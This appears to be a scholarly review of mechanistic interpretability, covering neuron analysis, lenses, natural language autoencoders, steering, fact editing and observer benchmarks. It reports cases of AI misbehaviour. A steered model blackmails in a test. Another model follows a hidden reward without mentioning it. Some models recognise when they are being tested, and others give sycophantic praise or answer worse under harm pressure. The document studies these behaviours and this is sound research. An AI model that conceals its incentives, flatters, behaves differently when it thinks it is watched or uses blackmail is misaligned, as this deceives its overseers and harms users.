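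The simulation result is the more informative of the two because simulation tests how strongly the neuron is active at each token. Telling relevant passages from random text is easy if the neuron responds to a topic such as Colorado. But even a good simulation leaves more than a quarter of the repairable damage unexplained, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

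Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached similar conclusions by looking at what neurons add to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 that is active on questions about a password-cracking tool and about who wrote a Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron promotes "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. They estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these mostly represent related concepts. In *Part 2*, they found that individual neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

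Cammarata's essay drew sharp criticism. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. testingthewaters (2026) praised the work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, but pointed out that interpretability should help to explain surprising behaviour in new situations. The prompts researchers use to judge a neuron therefore matter, because a neuron that seems to have a single function on ordinary text could have another on the unusual prompt that led to a failure.

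The most detailed criticism so far concerns sparsity. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models need more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Tigges and colleagues' figure also leaves out a shared expert that processes every token. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%, although inneratom-ai found that 12% would be enough if one ranked all the neurons together.

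The model needs 286,000 neurons to predict text well in general, which is too many for anyone to read through, but the choice between "reject" and "approve" may depend on far fewer. The criticism therefore weakens the claim that large models are simple overall more than it weakens the claim that single neurons can be interpreted.

Legible neurons also do not rule out all superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two ideas. A model has many more neurons across its layers than its residual stream has dimensions, so the vectors that the neurons write to the stream must overlap even if every neuron has one clear role.

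If rival teams agreed to use neurons as the parts of their explanations, they would have one less source of disagreement, but they could still reach different explanations. Méloux and colleagues studied toy networks with only a handful of neurons, and most of the thousands of explanations they found assigned each step to a single neuron.

### When two explanations conflict

Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct set of parts, an assumption they call the "One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without having to decide which level is the real one. A part at one level, such as a nerve cell that fires, is itself a mechanism made of smaller parts. Philosophers use the term explanatory pluralism for the general view that understanding a system often takes several models that serve different aims.

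Williams and colleagues apply this pluralist view to feature splitting, in which one sparse autoencoder finds a single feature where another finds several narrower ones. On their view, both results could be useful, though many researchers treat splitting as a sign that they haven't found the true features yet. A feature for debt in general might be enough to explain to an applicant why the model rejected her, while separate features for mortgages and credit cards might help an engineer work out why the model treats homeowners harshly. Williams and colleagues would judge each set of features by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding.

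This is a good reply to the worry about different levels of detail, but it doesn't account for the toy experiments. Méloux and colleagues fixed the question and the kind of explanation in advance, and counted two explanations as incompatible if they gave different algorithms or placed the same algorithm in different neurons. They do consider the pragmatic view that having several explanations might not matter if each of them predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results.

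Two circuits proposed for one decision conflict if they make incompatible predictions about cases that nobody has tried. A list of neurons and a feature for debt are compatible if those neurons produce the feature, which a researcher can check by ablating them. Two separate routes to the same rejection are also compatible, since a model can have both. But "the model rejects people whose debts exceed 40% of income" conflicts with "the model rejects people who have missed payments", even if the two rules agree on every past application. They predict different verdicts for an applicant with high debts and a perfect payment record, so even a pluralist has to accept that at least one of them is wrong.

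Other rival explanations would give the same predictions for every possible application and differ only on what would happen if someone changed the model's activations. An applicant who wants to know what to fix before she reapplies can use either explanation, but an engineer who plans to change the model's decisions by removing a neuron needs to know which is right.

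## Whether circuits can reveal beliefs, goals and reasons

Suppose a model refuses to help a user test the login page of her own website, and she asks why. "It mistook the request for an attack" would answer her question. A circuit for the refusal would consist of attention heads and features that raised the probability of "I can't help with that". Even if researchers agreed that the model used this circuit, that it covered most of the computation and that no other explanation fit the evidence as well, they would still have to show that part of the circuit represented her request as an attack to answer her question.

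People usually explain someone's actions by giving that person's reasons, which combine beliefs with goals. A circuit shows what caused a model's output, but only some causes are reasons. A driver brakes because she sees a child in the road and because a muscle in her leg contracts, but only the first of these causes is her reason for braking.

### Levels of description

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that understanding an information-processing system takes three levels of description. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs and the steps that turn one into the other. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. A cash register, for example, adds prices. It may add the digits from right to left,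 carrying as it goes, and it may use cogs or chips to do this. A customer who thinks her bill is too high needs to know which prices the register added, which she couldn't learn from a description of its cogs.

Research on circuits usually starts at a low level, with heads, neurons and the connections between them. Lindsey and colleagues give an algorithmic-level account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, in which the model estimates the size of the sum and separately works out its last digit. They could give this account only after deciding what the features stood for. Saying that a model "took the request for an attack" also requires a claim about what the model represented, and it implies something about what the model was trying to do or avoid.

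### Vehicles and contents

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. If someone prints the word "red" in black ink, the vehicle is black and the content is the colour red. In a language model, the vehicle is a pattern of activation and the content is whatever the pattern stands for. Researchers can measure the vehicle exactly, but they have to infer the content, and this is easy to forget when a feature has a neat label.

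In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) gives the example of a "sycophancy" feature that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, which is active when the model is being sycophantic. People can flatter without thinking about flattery, or even having the concept, so the feature may not represent sycophancy. If the model praises a bad poem while the feature is active, the feature could be part of a goal of being sycophantic, in which case the model set out to flatter the poet. It could also be a state that only accompanies flattery, and then the label describes the model's behaviour but not its reasons. Amplifying the feature might produce more flattery in either case, so a successful steering experiment wouldn't show which is true.

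Chalmers describes two kinds of principle that philosophers use to assign content to a state. Information principles assign it based on what causes the state, so a neuron that fires when an edge is in view represents edges. Use principles assign it based on the state's effects, so a pattern represents cats if it makes the system talk about cats or look for them. Information principles work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use principles often leave several interpretations open, so many theories combine the two.

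When researchers label a feature only from the texts that activate it, the label relies on information alone and can depend heavily on which texts they try. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott describe a 2021 case in which researchers looked for the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in BERT and found a convincing pattern. When they used another dataset, the sentences that activated the neuron most were quite different and didn't fit the pattern.

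### Logging a model's thoughts

Chalmers wants researchers to explain AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that an applicant's debts are high. An attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true, supposing it for the sake of argument or giving it a probability of 25%.

A list of active concepts doesn't show which proposition the model is representing, or whether the model believes that proposition or has it as a goal. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we knew that a model was representing lenders rejecting members of some group, it may believe that this often happens or have it as a goal, and a bank would want to know which.

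Chalmers's long-term aim is thought logging, in which a second system takes the full computational facts about a model and lists its attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. An extension, reason logging, would link each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it. In the refusal example, it would link the decision to refuse to a belief that the request was an attack and a goal of not assisting attacks. A complete log is probably impossible, because anyone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes endlessly many things that follow from it, such as that Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese. Chalmers would therefore log only the active or most important attitudes.

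He considers four existing methods. In causal tracing, a use of activation patching, researchers disrupt a model's processing of a phrase such as "The Eiffel Tower", then restore activations to see which ones bring back the answer "Paris".

| Method | What it could log | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | A single fact, such as where the Eiffel Tower is | Researchers must choose the fact in advance; a model edited to place the tower in Rome may not complete "Rome has a tower called" with its name |
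| Probes | Whether a given statement is true, such as that a black piece is on a certain square in the board game Othello | Researchers need to know the right answers; it is unclear how to extend the method to goals |
| Sparse autoencoders | Concepts that nobody chose in advance | Most features are not whole propositions, and may not show attitudes |
| Chain of thought | Propositions, goals and probabilities that are already in words | The text is often inaccurate or incomplete |

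Feng and colleagues (2024) built probes that can recover some whole propositions from a model's activations. One probe detects names, another detects countries, and a third detects which name the model has bound to which country. Together they can recover "Greg lives in Italy" and distinguish it from other combinations of the same concepts. But the probes work only for kinds of facts that the researchers set up beforehand, and they don't reveal the model's goals.

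Many people would object that language models have no beliefs or goals because they have no minds. Chalmers replies that researchers can use broader notions that don't require a mind. A thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, whether or not it believes or wants anything. These notions are enough to answer the user's question about the refusal, because she is asking only how the model classified her request.

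A harder problem is deciding when an activation counts as a belief or a goal. Suppose a loan model rejects indebted applicants. It might aim to avoid losses and believe that debts lead to default, or it might aim to follow the bank's rules and believe that they exclude these applicants. Both explanations fit the rejections. Evidence from inside the model might favour one of them, but only with a theory that connects activations to attitudes. Chalmers acknowledges that nobody has a complete theory of this kind, but hopes that partial ones will be enough for particular systems or attitudes.

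A log would also omit how the model arrived at its attitudes. The small network that flags inconsistent loan applications could do so by counting the items present or by comparing them. The log would contain the same judgement in both cases, even though the two methods would give different results on some applications that the bank hasn't yet tried. Chalmers accepts that an algorithmic explanation will often predict better, but argues that it may be too hard for people to follow, can miss generalisations, and doesn't tell people why the system acted. The last objection is too strong if "why" includes causes, but it is correct for a user who asks for a reason.

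### The objection from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that language models contain simple inner processes for researchers to find. They class the models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through weak, nonlinear connections and the whole has properties that the parts lack. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing every molecule, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour by adding up the contributions of individual neurons.

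Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that the size of leading models makes it unlikely that an explanation short enough to keep in mind could capture their behaviour. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation takes up perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph were enough, the model itself could probably have been much smaller. The paragraph will leave out unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and those are often the dangerous ones. As evidence, they list methods that had disappointing results. In 2023, for instance, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that were involved in one task. When the team slightly changed the task's format, those parts accounted for less of the model's performance.

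The argument from size is a reason to doubt that a paragraph could explain a whole model, but a single decision may need much less explanation. A country's tax code runs to thousands of pages, yet one sentence can explain why a particular taxpayer owes €200. Some decisions won't have such a short explanation. Hendrycks and Hiscott compare them to a driver's choice between two adjacent parking spaces, which can result from countless influences that she couldn't name. A decision on a borderline loan application might well be like this.

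Hendrycks and Hiscott's comparison with the weather is a weaker objection than it seems, because mechanisms exist at many levels. Meteorologists explain a storm by a cold front that pushes under warm, moist air and lifts it until the water condenses. This is a mechanism in the sense of Machamer and colleagues, because it has parts (the front and the warm air) and activities (pushing and lifting), and they let explanations stop at the level that researchers in a field treat as unproblematic. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and amplifies or suppresses them, for example to make a model more honest. A researcher who suppresses such a pattern and finds that the model no longer refuses has also found a cause inside the model. She can explain the refusal without working up to that cause from single neurons.

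### The objection that researchers look in the wrong place

Pafla and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether the inside of a model is the main place to look. One of the "ontological obstacles" they describe is that people may mistake categories they have imposed on a model for the model's own. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith called this an inscription error.

They also hold that people come to understand a system by using it. In their example, a clinic scores patients with chest pain. An abnormal heart trace and a raised level of the protein troponin each add 1 point, being over 65 adds 0.5, and a clear cause outside the heart subtracts 1. Patients with at least 2 points get a fast-track review by a cardiologist. A patient over 65 with an abnormal trace has 1.5 points. When her troponin comes back high, she has 2.5, and any nurse can see what changed the decision and what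 would change it back. The clinic later adds a chatbot, which gives fluent reasons for its recommendations. But when a doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin changed, it replies that this depends on the overall picture.

Pafla and colleagues conclude that the score explains its decisions because staff can check it and act on it, and that showing them the chatbot's internals wouldn't help them in the same way. This is a good account of what clinic staff need, and like the European court's ruling on credit scores, it emphasizes knowing what would have changed the outcome. Pafla and colleagues limit their claim to everyday use of open-ended chat systems and accept that internal analysis can help experts find faults. An engineer who wants to know whether the chatbot ignored the troponin result, or registered it but gave it little weight, still has to examine the chatbot's internals.

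The warning about inscription errors also applies to experts, and it is especially relevant to two methods from 2026 that put a model's activations into words.

### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's Jacobian lens lists the words that an activation disposes a model to say, immediately or later on. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start by calculating how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, at the same token position and at later ones. They average these effects over many positions and 1,000 prompts:

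$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t .$$

This gives one matrix for each layer. To read an activation $h_\ell$, they multiply it by the matrix and then apply the model's own final steps,

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big),$$

where $W_U$ contains the unembedding vectors and norm is the final normalisation. Every token in the vocabulary gets a score, and the researchers read the top few. The averaging is there because an activation might promote a word in one context for reasons peculiar to that context. The average over many contexts picks out a more general readiness to say it.

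The lens therefore assigns content according to how the model uses a representation, whereas labels for sparse autoencoder features usually rest on the information a feature carries. The lens also leaves less room for inscription errors because its labels are calculated. But it can only produce tokens from the model's vocabulary, and people still have to interpret the resulting list.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses this representation to answer, Gurnee and colleagues take the lens's directions for "spider" and "ant", measure how much of each the activation contains, and swap the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, hypothetical amounts of 5 and 1 would become 1 and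 5. After the swap, the model answers 6 instead of 8.

Across 50 prompts that require an unstated intermediate step like this one, swaps produced the predicted answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers. This suggests that the "ant" direction doesn't simply contain some "6", because then both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

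Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether the lens captures the part of a representation that affects the model's answer. They built a probe for each intermediate concept, then split each probe into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10–15% of the probe's variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also held the relevant lens directions at their normal values. This is strong evidence that the model reasons with these concepts in the form the lens detects.

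The lens can list words that the model is not using for its current task. When Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, the lens showed "Spanish" whatever the task. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked to name the language, and changed the author it named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the "Spanish" on the list as the reason the model continued in Spanish. The lens can also miss information that the model is using. For example, a model can break lines of text at a consistent width while the lens shows no number for that width. Numbers appear when the model is asked for the length of a line, which it gives as 46.

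One experiment comes closer to finding an intention. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch. The prompt mentioned both strategies, but the lens strongly showed only the one that suited the outcome. Swapping the directions for the two strategies reversed the model's choice in both cases.

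Even here, the lens only lists concepts, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that it doesn't show how the model connects them, the limitation Chalmers illustrated with "kill" and "humans". A phrase like "prompt injection" comes out as two separate tokens, some lists make no sense to the researchers, and the results are mostly noise in the first third of the network. Swaps also work less well in some areas. In tests that replaced one country, month, animal or number word with another across a range of questions, only 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer. Doubling the strength raised this to 101. Swaps of number words were the least successful.

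Lists of single words also tempt people to invent a story that connects them. Researchers told Claude not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied out a sentence. "Damn" appeared in the lens in 82% of trials, and words beginning with "fail" in 93%. Neither appeared when they told it to think about the same thing. The instruction itself could have produced these words, whether or not the model failed, so they don't show that it noticed a failure and was annoyed. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this, though they tentatively read the words as a trace of the model monitoring its own thinking.

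The title of Gurnee and colleagues' paper refers to a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the comparison between the model and this theory in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences, and an explanation of a decision doesn't depend on the answer.

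In October 2026, Anthropic described a refinement called the J++ lens. Some positions contribute very noisy effects to the average, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey sort each layer's activations into clusters and calculate a separate matrix for each cluster. They then combine these into one matrix per layer, using learned weights that mostly discard clusters that give poor results. They also filter out spurious words. In their tests, the new lens showed the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than the original did, though Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. Discarding poor results could make the lists look more sensible than the model's processing is, so swapping experiments are as necessary as before.

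### Turning activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in whole sentences, which can express connections that a list of words leaves out. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they are studying. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which keeps only the model's earlier layers, sees the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average error,

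$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $R$ is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that allow a better reconstruction. The researchers report the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. The autoencoders they tested reached 0.6 to 0.8.

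This objective doesn't require a description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling the order of their points. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

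A more serious concern is that the descriptions get their initial style and subject matter from Claude Opus 4.5. The verbalizer writes nonsense without preparation, so the researchers first trained it on text by Opus. They gave Opus snippets of text, without the activations, and asked what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They acknowledge that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. Pafla and colleagues could fairly object that this is likely to cause inscription errors, since the verbalizer starts by imitating one model's guesses about what models think. But this first stage explained only 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance, so later training made the descriptions considerably more informative about the activations.

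Researchers can test a description by editing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", this time with Claude Opus 4.6. The description of the model's activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the activation. When they added the difference with enough strength, the model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6.

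This test can't rule out that the edit simply promoted the word "mouse". Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the description, replacing the reward for even numbers with a penalty. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change to the activation. The edited description contained no number for the model to repeat, so the result suggests that the description had captured how the model represented the reward. The result is fragile, though, because the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

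Descriptions often include invented details. One description, for a text about Korean historical records, named a source, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims were also more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too unreliable to use for checking single claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training, even though the reconstructions improved.

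All these checks concern claims about the input text, which anyone can compare with the text itself, but claims about what the model believed can't be checked this way. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so the conclusions it draws from an activation could be ones the original model never drew.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to get around this problem by studying a model's belief that a conversation is a test. They made changes that ought to strengthen or weaken the belief and checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly. The descriptions mentioned being tested more often in evaluations than in ordinary use. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic made these mentions less frequent or left their frequency unchanged. Adding and subtracting a direction linked to being tested also had the expected effects. These results are better evidence than a plausible description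 alone, though the researchers don't treat them as a measure of how strongly the model holds the belief.

Two of the 50 ordinary coding conversations checked also counted as showing awareness of a test, and both were about designing evaluations. The descriptions probably reflected the subject of the conversation, which a grader mistook for a belief about the situation. Chalmers warns about this confusion between concepts and attitudes.

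The same confusion could arise with the user who wanted to test her login page. If the verbalizer produces a sentence about attacks from an activation in the middle of her request, that sentence might reflect the model's judgement of her, the general subject of website security, or the verbalizer's own guess. A researcher could rewrite the request so that it still discusses attacks but makes clear that the user owns the site. If the model then complies and the description no longer treats her as an attacker, it becomes much more plausible that the model refused the original request because it took it for an attack. If the model still refuses, it probably refused the original for some other reason.

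## Whether controlling a decision shows that it has been explained

Suppose a researcher studying the refused request about the login page subtracts a particular direction from the model's activations, and the model then helps. Zhang and colleagues would like more research to end in changes like this. The researcher can control the decision, at least on this prompt. Whether she can explain it depends on how she made the change and on what other changes would have had the same effect.

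### Steering and editing

The simplest kind of steering adds a direction $d$ to the residual stream at some layer,

$$h' = h + \alpha d,$$

where $h$ is the original activation and $\alpha$ sets the strength. To find $d$, researchers often average the activations over prompts that have some property, such as harmful requests, and subtract the average over prompts that don't. A single pair of contrasting prompts is sometimes enough.

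A researcher can also rescale what the activation already contains. If $d$ has length 1, the activation contains an amount $h \cdot d$ of it, and

$$h' = h + (c-1)(h \cdot d)\,d$$

multiplies that amount by $c$. Setting $c$ to 0 removes the direction and setting it to 2 doubles it. To rescale a neuron, an attention head or a feature from a sparse autoencoder, she multiplies its output by $c$ in the same way. Rescaling does nothing to an activation that contains none of the direction, whereas adding puts the direction there regardless. Removing a direction therefore tests whether the model depended on it in this decision. Adding one only shows what the model would do if it had more of it.

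Steering leaves the weights as they were, but editing changes them. Take a matrix $W$ in a feed-forward block that receives an input $k$, the pattern for "Eiffel Tower", and returns $Wk$, which leads the model to say "Paris". To make it return some other vector $v$, a researcher can use

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}.$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$. Any other input $k_2$ receives the same correction multiplied by $(k \cdot k_2)/(k \cdot k)$, so an input perpendicular to $k$ is unaffected, and one with a ratio of 0.3 gets 30% of the change. In 2022, Meng and colleagues edited facts with a refined version of this method that disturbs common inputs less.

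### Control without understanding

It is risky to infer that an intervention has found the cause of a language model's decision just because it changes the decision, since many interventions can do that. Suppose that at the last layer the logit for helping is 3 below the logit for refusing, and that some arbitrary direction raises this difference by 0.1 per unit of strength. Ignoring normalisation, adding the direction at a strength of 31 makes the model help, whatever the direction represents. Researchers therefore compare their results with those of random directions. They also look for side effects, because such a large change may wreck the rest of the text.

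Steering can also make a model do something it never did unmodified, which leaves no original decision to explain. In the blackmail test described by Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognised the scenario as a test and refused to take part. Strengthening a desperation feature led it to blackmail, but this doesn't explain a decision by the unmodified model.

People can correct a real fault without knowing its cause, as some participants did with CLIP in the study by Labarta and colleagues. Smith and colleagues draw a similar lesson from an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which steering was highly effective although the researchers' understanding of the model was very incomplete.

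*ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why control can require so little knowledge. It defines an observer as anything that estimates an internal state or the effect of an intervention. If the true quantity and the observer's estimate are both linear functions of the activations, plus a constant, then the estimate is correct in every state the allowed interventions can reach if and only if it is correct in the starting state and responds correctly to changes in the directions those interventions can move the activations. Its response to changes in other directions can be wrong by any amount.

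Suppose a loan model computes a risk score as twice its internal value for debts plus three times its value for postcode. An engineer believes the score is just twice the debts value. She is studying an applicant whose postcode value is 0, and she can edit only the debts value. She can set this applicant's score to whatever she wants and predict it correctly every time, but her explanation omits postcode, so she will be wrong about any applicant whose postcode value is not 0.

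She might also think that she has more control than she does. Suppose she repeatedly edits along one direction until her estimate reaches a target. If $g$ is the gap between the target and her estimate at the start, the true gap after $T$ edits is

$$(1+\rho)\,p^{T} g - \rho g - b .$$

Here $p$ is the share of the estimated gap that remains after each edit, $b$ is the amount by which the true score exceeds her estimate at the start, and $\rho$ is the relative difference between the score's real response to an edit and the response she expects. Suppose she wants to raise the score by 1, her first estimate is correct ($b = 0$), and the score responds 20% less than she expects ($\rho = -0.2$). As $p^T$ shrinks towards zero, her estimate approaches the target, but the true score approaches a value 0.2 below it.

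Erramilli tested this formula on tiny transformers trained to compute a number from two yes-or-no features. Each edit passed through nonlinear layers, but the predicted final error still correlated at 0.95 with the actual error. The experiment also shows that knowing more about a mechanism can help. When the two features had an extra effect in combination, an observer that represented this effect, paired with a matching edit direction, reduced the error over the whole run by 29%. This pairing had no reliable advantage when the extra effect was absent.

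### Interventions that test an explanation

An intervention is better evidence when a researcher works out a mechanism first and then uses the intervention to check it. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this with a behaviour they call harm pressure. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-choice questions, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when they put a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer.

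They traced the errors to attention. Features that detect harm combine with a refusal feature to reduce certain heads' attention to the correct option. Suppressing this one refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%, recovering about 87% of the lost accuracy.

The recovery would be weak evidence by itself, because suppressing refusal ought to make a model more helpful under almost any explanation of why it withholds answers. It is more convincing here because the researchers also described the steps between the feature and the wrong letter. A stricter test would suppress the feature but hold the attention scores at their reduced values. If accuracy still recovered, the attention explanation would be wrong.

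An intervention can also show what an explanation leaves out. When a model answered "blue" to a question about the colour of a sapphire, Anthropic's researchers found three active features with similar standard descriptions. They interpret one as a feature for colour in general, another as a feature for red, green and blue as a group, and the last as a feature for naming blue. Only inhibiting the last changed the answer, which became "red". This supports their interpretation of that feature, but the interpretation only helps to explain why the model said "blue". It doesn't explain why the runner-up was "red" rather than "green".

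A failed attempt at control is informative too. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in GPT-2 small only because removing the name movers had so little effect.

### Locating a fact and editing it

The work on facts by Meng and colleagues is the best-known case of researchers finding a part of a model and then using it for control. They first used causal tracing on subjects such as "The Eiffel Tower" to find which activations, when restored, bring back the answer. Among the feed-forward blocks, those in the middle layers mattered most, at the last token of the subject. They then edited a block in that range, and the model stated the new fact. The edit's success seemed to confirm that the fact had been stored there.

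In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits to a fact work best in the layers that tracing picks out, as they should if tracing finds where the fact is stored. They traced facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and edited the same facts at various layers. The correlation between tracing results and editing success was close to zero, and edits often worked well in layers where tracing gave little sign of the fact. They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or amplifying it. In one variant, tracing helped predict success, but which layer they edited predicted it far better.

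The way such edits work makes this less surprising. The researcher searches for a vector $v$ that makes the later layers produce "Rome", and since every layer adds to the same residual stream, she can probably find a suitable vector at many of them. A successful edit at one layer therefore doesn't show that the model stored the original fact there.

Tracing could still be right about which layers the model normally uses to recall a fact, because the best place to override a fact may be somewhere else. But a successful edit at a layer does not show that the fact is stored there. The edit may not even have changed a fact in the ordinary sense. Chalmers observes that a model edited to put the Eiffel Tower in Rome may not name it when asked about towers in Rome.

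### Predicting effects and choosing interventions

Hase and colleagues tested one way of locating facts in a model against a few ways of editing them. *ObserverBench* is a more general framework for testing whether a better estimate of what happens inside a model leads to better interventions. Each task fixes the model, the information available, the allowed actions, the rule for choosing among them and the test cases. It then scores the accuracy of the estimate separately from the results of the action it led to.

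One set of tasks uses 13 heads from the circuit with which GPT-2 small picks a name: the three name movers, eight backups and two negative name movers. The aim is to choose a set of heads whose removal reduces the right name's lead over the wrong one by a given amount $t$, such as one logit. If removing set $m$ reduces the lead by $Y_i(m)$ on prompt $i$, the loss is the average miss,

$$R_t(m) = \mathbb{E}_i\,\lvert Y_i(m) - t\rvert .$$

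Erramilli compared an observer that added up the effects of single heads with one that allowed for interactions between the three groups, as when backup heads take over from missing name movers. Both were trained on the same 160 measured sets. On new sets, the average error in predicting a set's mean effect was 0.486 for the simple observer and 0.395 for the one with interactions. But the sets they chose were about equally good, with losses of 1.016 and 1.015.

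The reason is that a set's mean effect $\mu(m)$ determines only part of the loss:

$$R_t(m) = \lvert \mu(m) - t\rvert + J_t(m),$$

where $J_t(m)$ is the extra loss that comes from variation between prompts. Removing one set of heads might reduce the lead by exactly one logit every time, while removing another reduces it by zero on half the prompts and two on the rest. Both have a mean of one, but for a target of one logit their losses are 0 and 1. Even an observer that knew every mean perfectly would have picked the best set in only 3 of 30 cases.

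Erramilli then trained an observer to predict the loss itself. On 512 new prompts with a target of one logit, its choices had a loss of 0.891, compared with 1.093 for an observer that used the same features to predict means. Doing nothing would have given a loss of 1.000. The new observer's choices were further from the target on average but varied less from prompt to prompt. Erramilli chose the one-logit target because a pilot study had favoured it. With a target of half a logit, the same method did 46% worse than doing nothing, so an observer can rank the available interventions well even when none is worth making.

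The approach partly carried over to the much larger Qwen2.5-7B, on a task of copying a value from earlier in the prompt. With eight heads to choose from, allowing for interactions cut the prediction error from 0.121 to 0.040, and predicting the loss directly gave choices 8.9% better than those from predicting means. These figures cover only prompts on which the unmodified model clearly preferred the right value to two alternatives.

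The GPT-2 results pose a problem for judging explanations by the interventions they lead to. The observer with interactions described more accurately how the heads work together, but this did not reliably improve its choices. The observer that chose best had learned which heads to remove for a given purpose, which tells us little about what those heads do. But the failure of mean effects also points to a gap in explanation. Someone asking about a single decision wants to know why removing certain heads changes that decision but not another, and a mean effect doesn't explain the difference.

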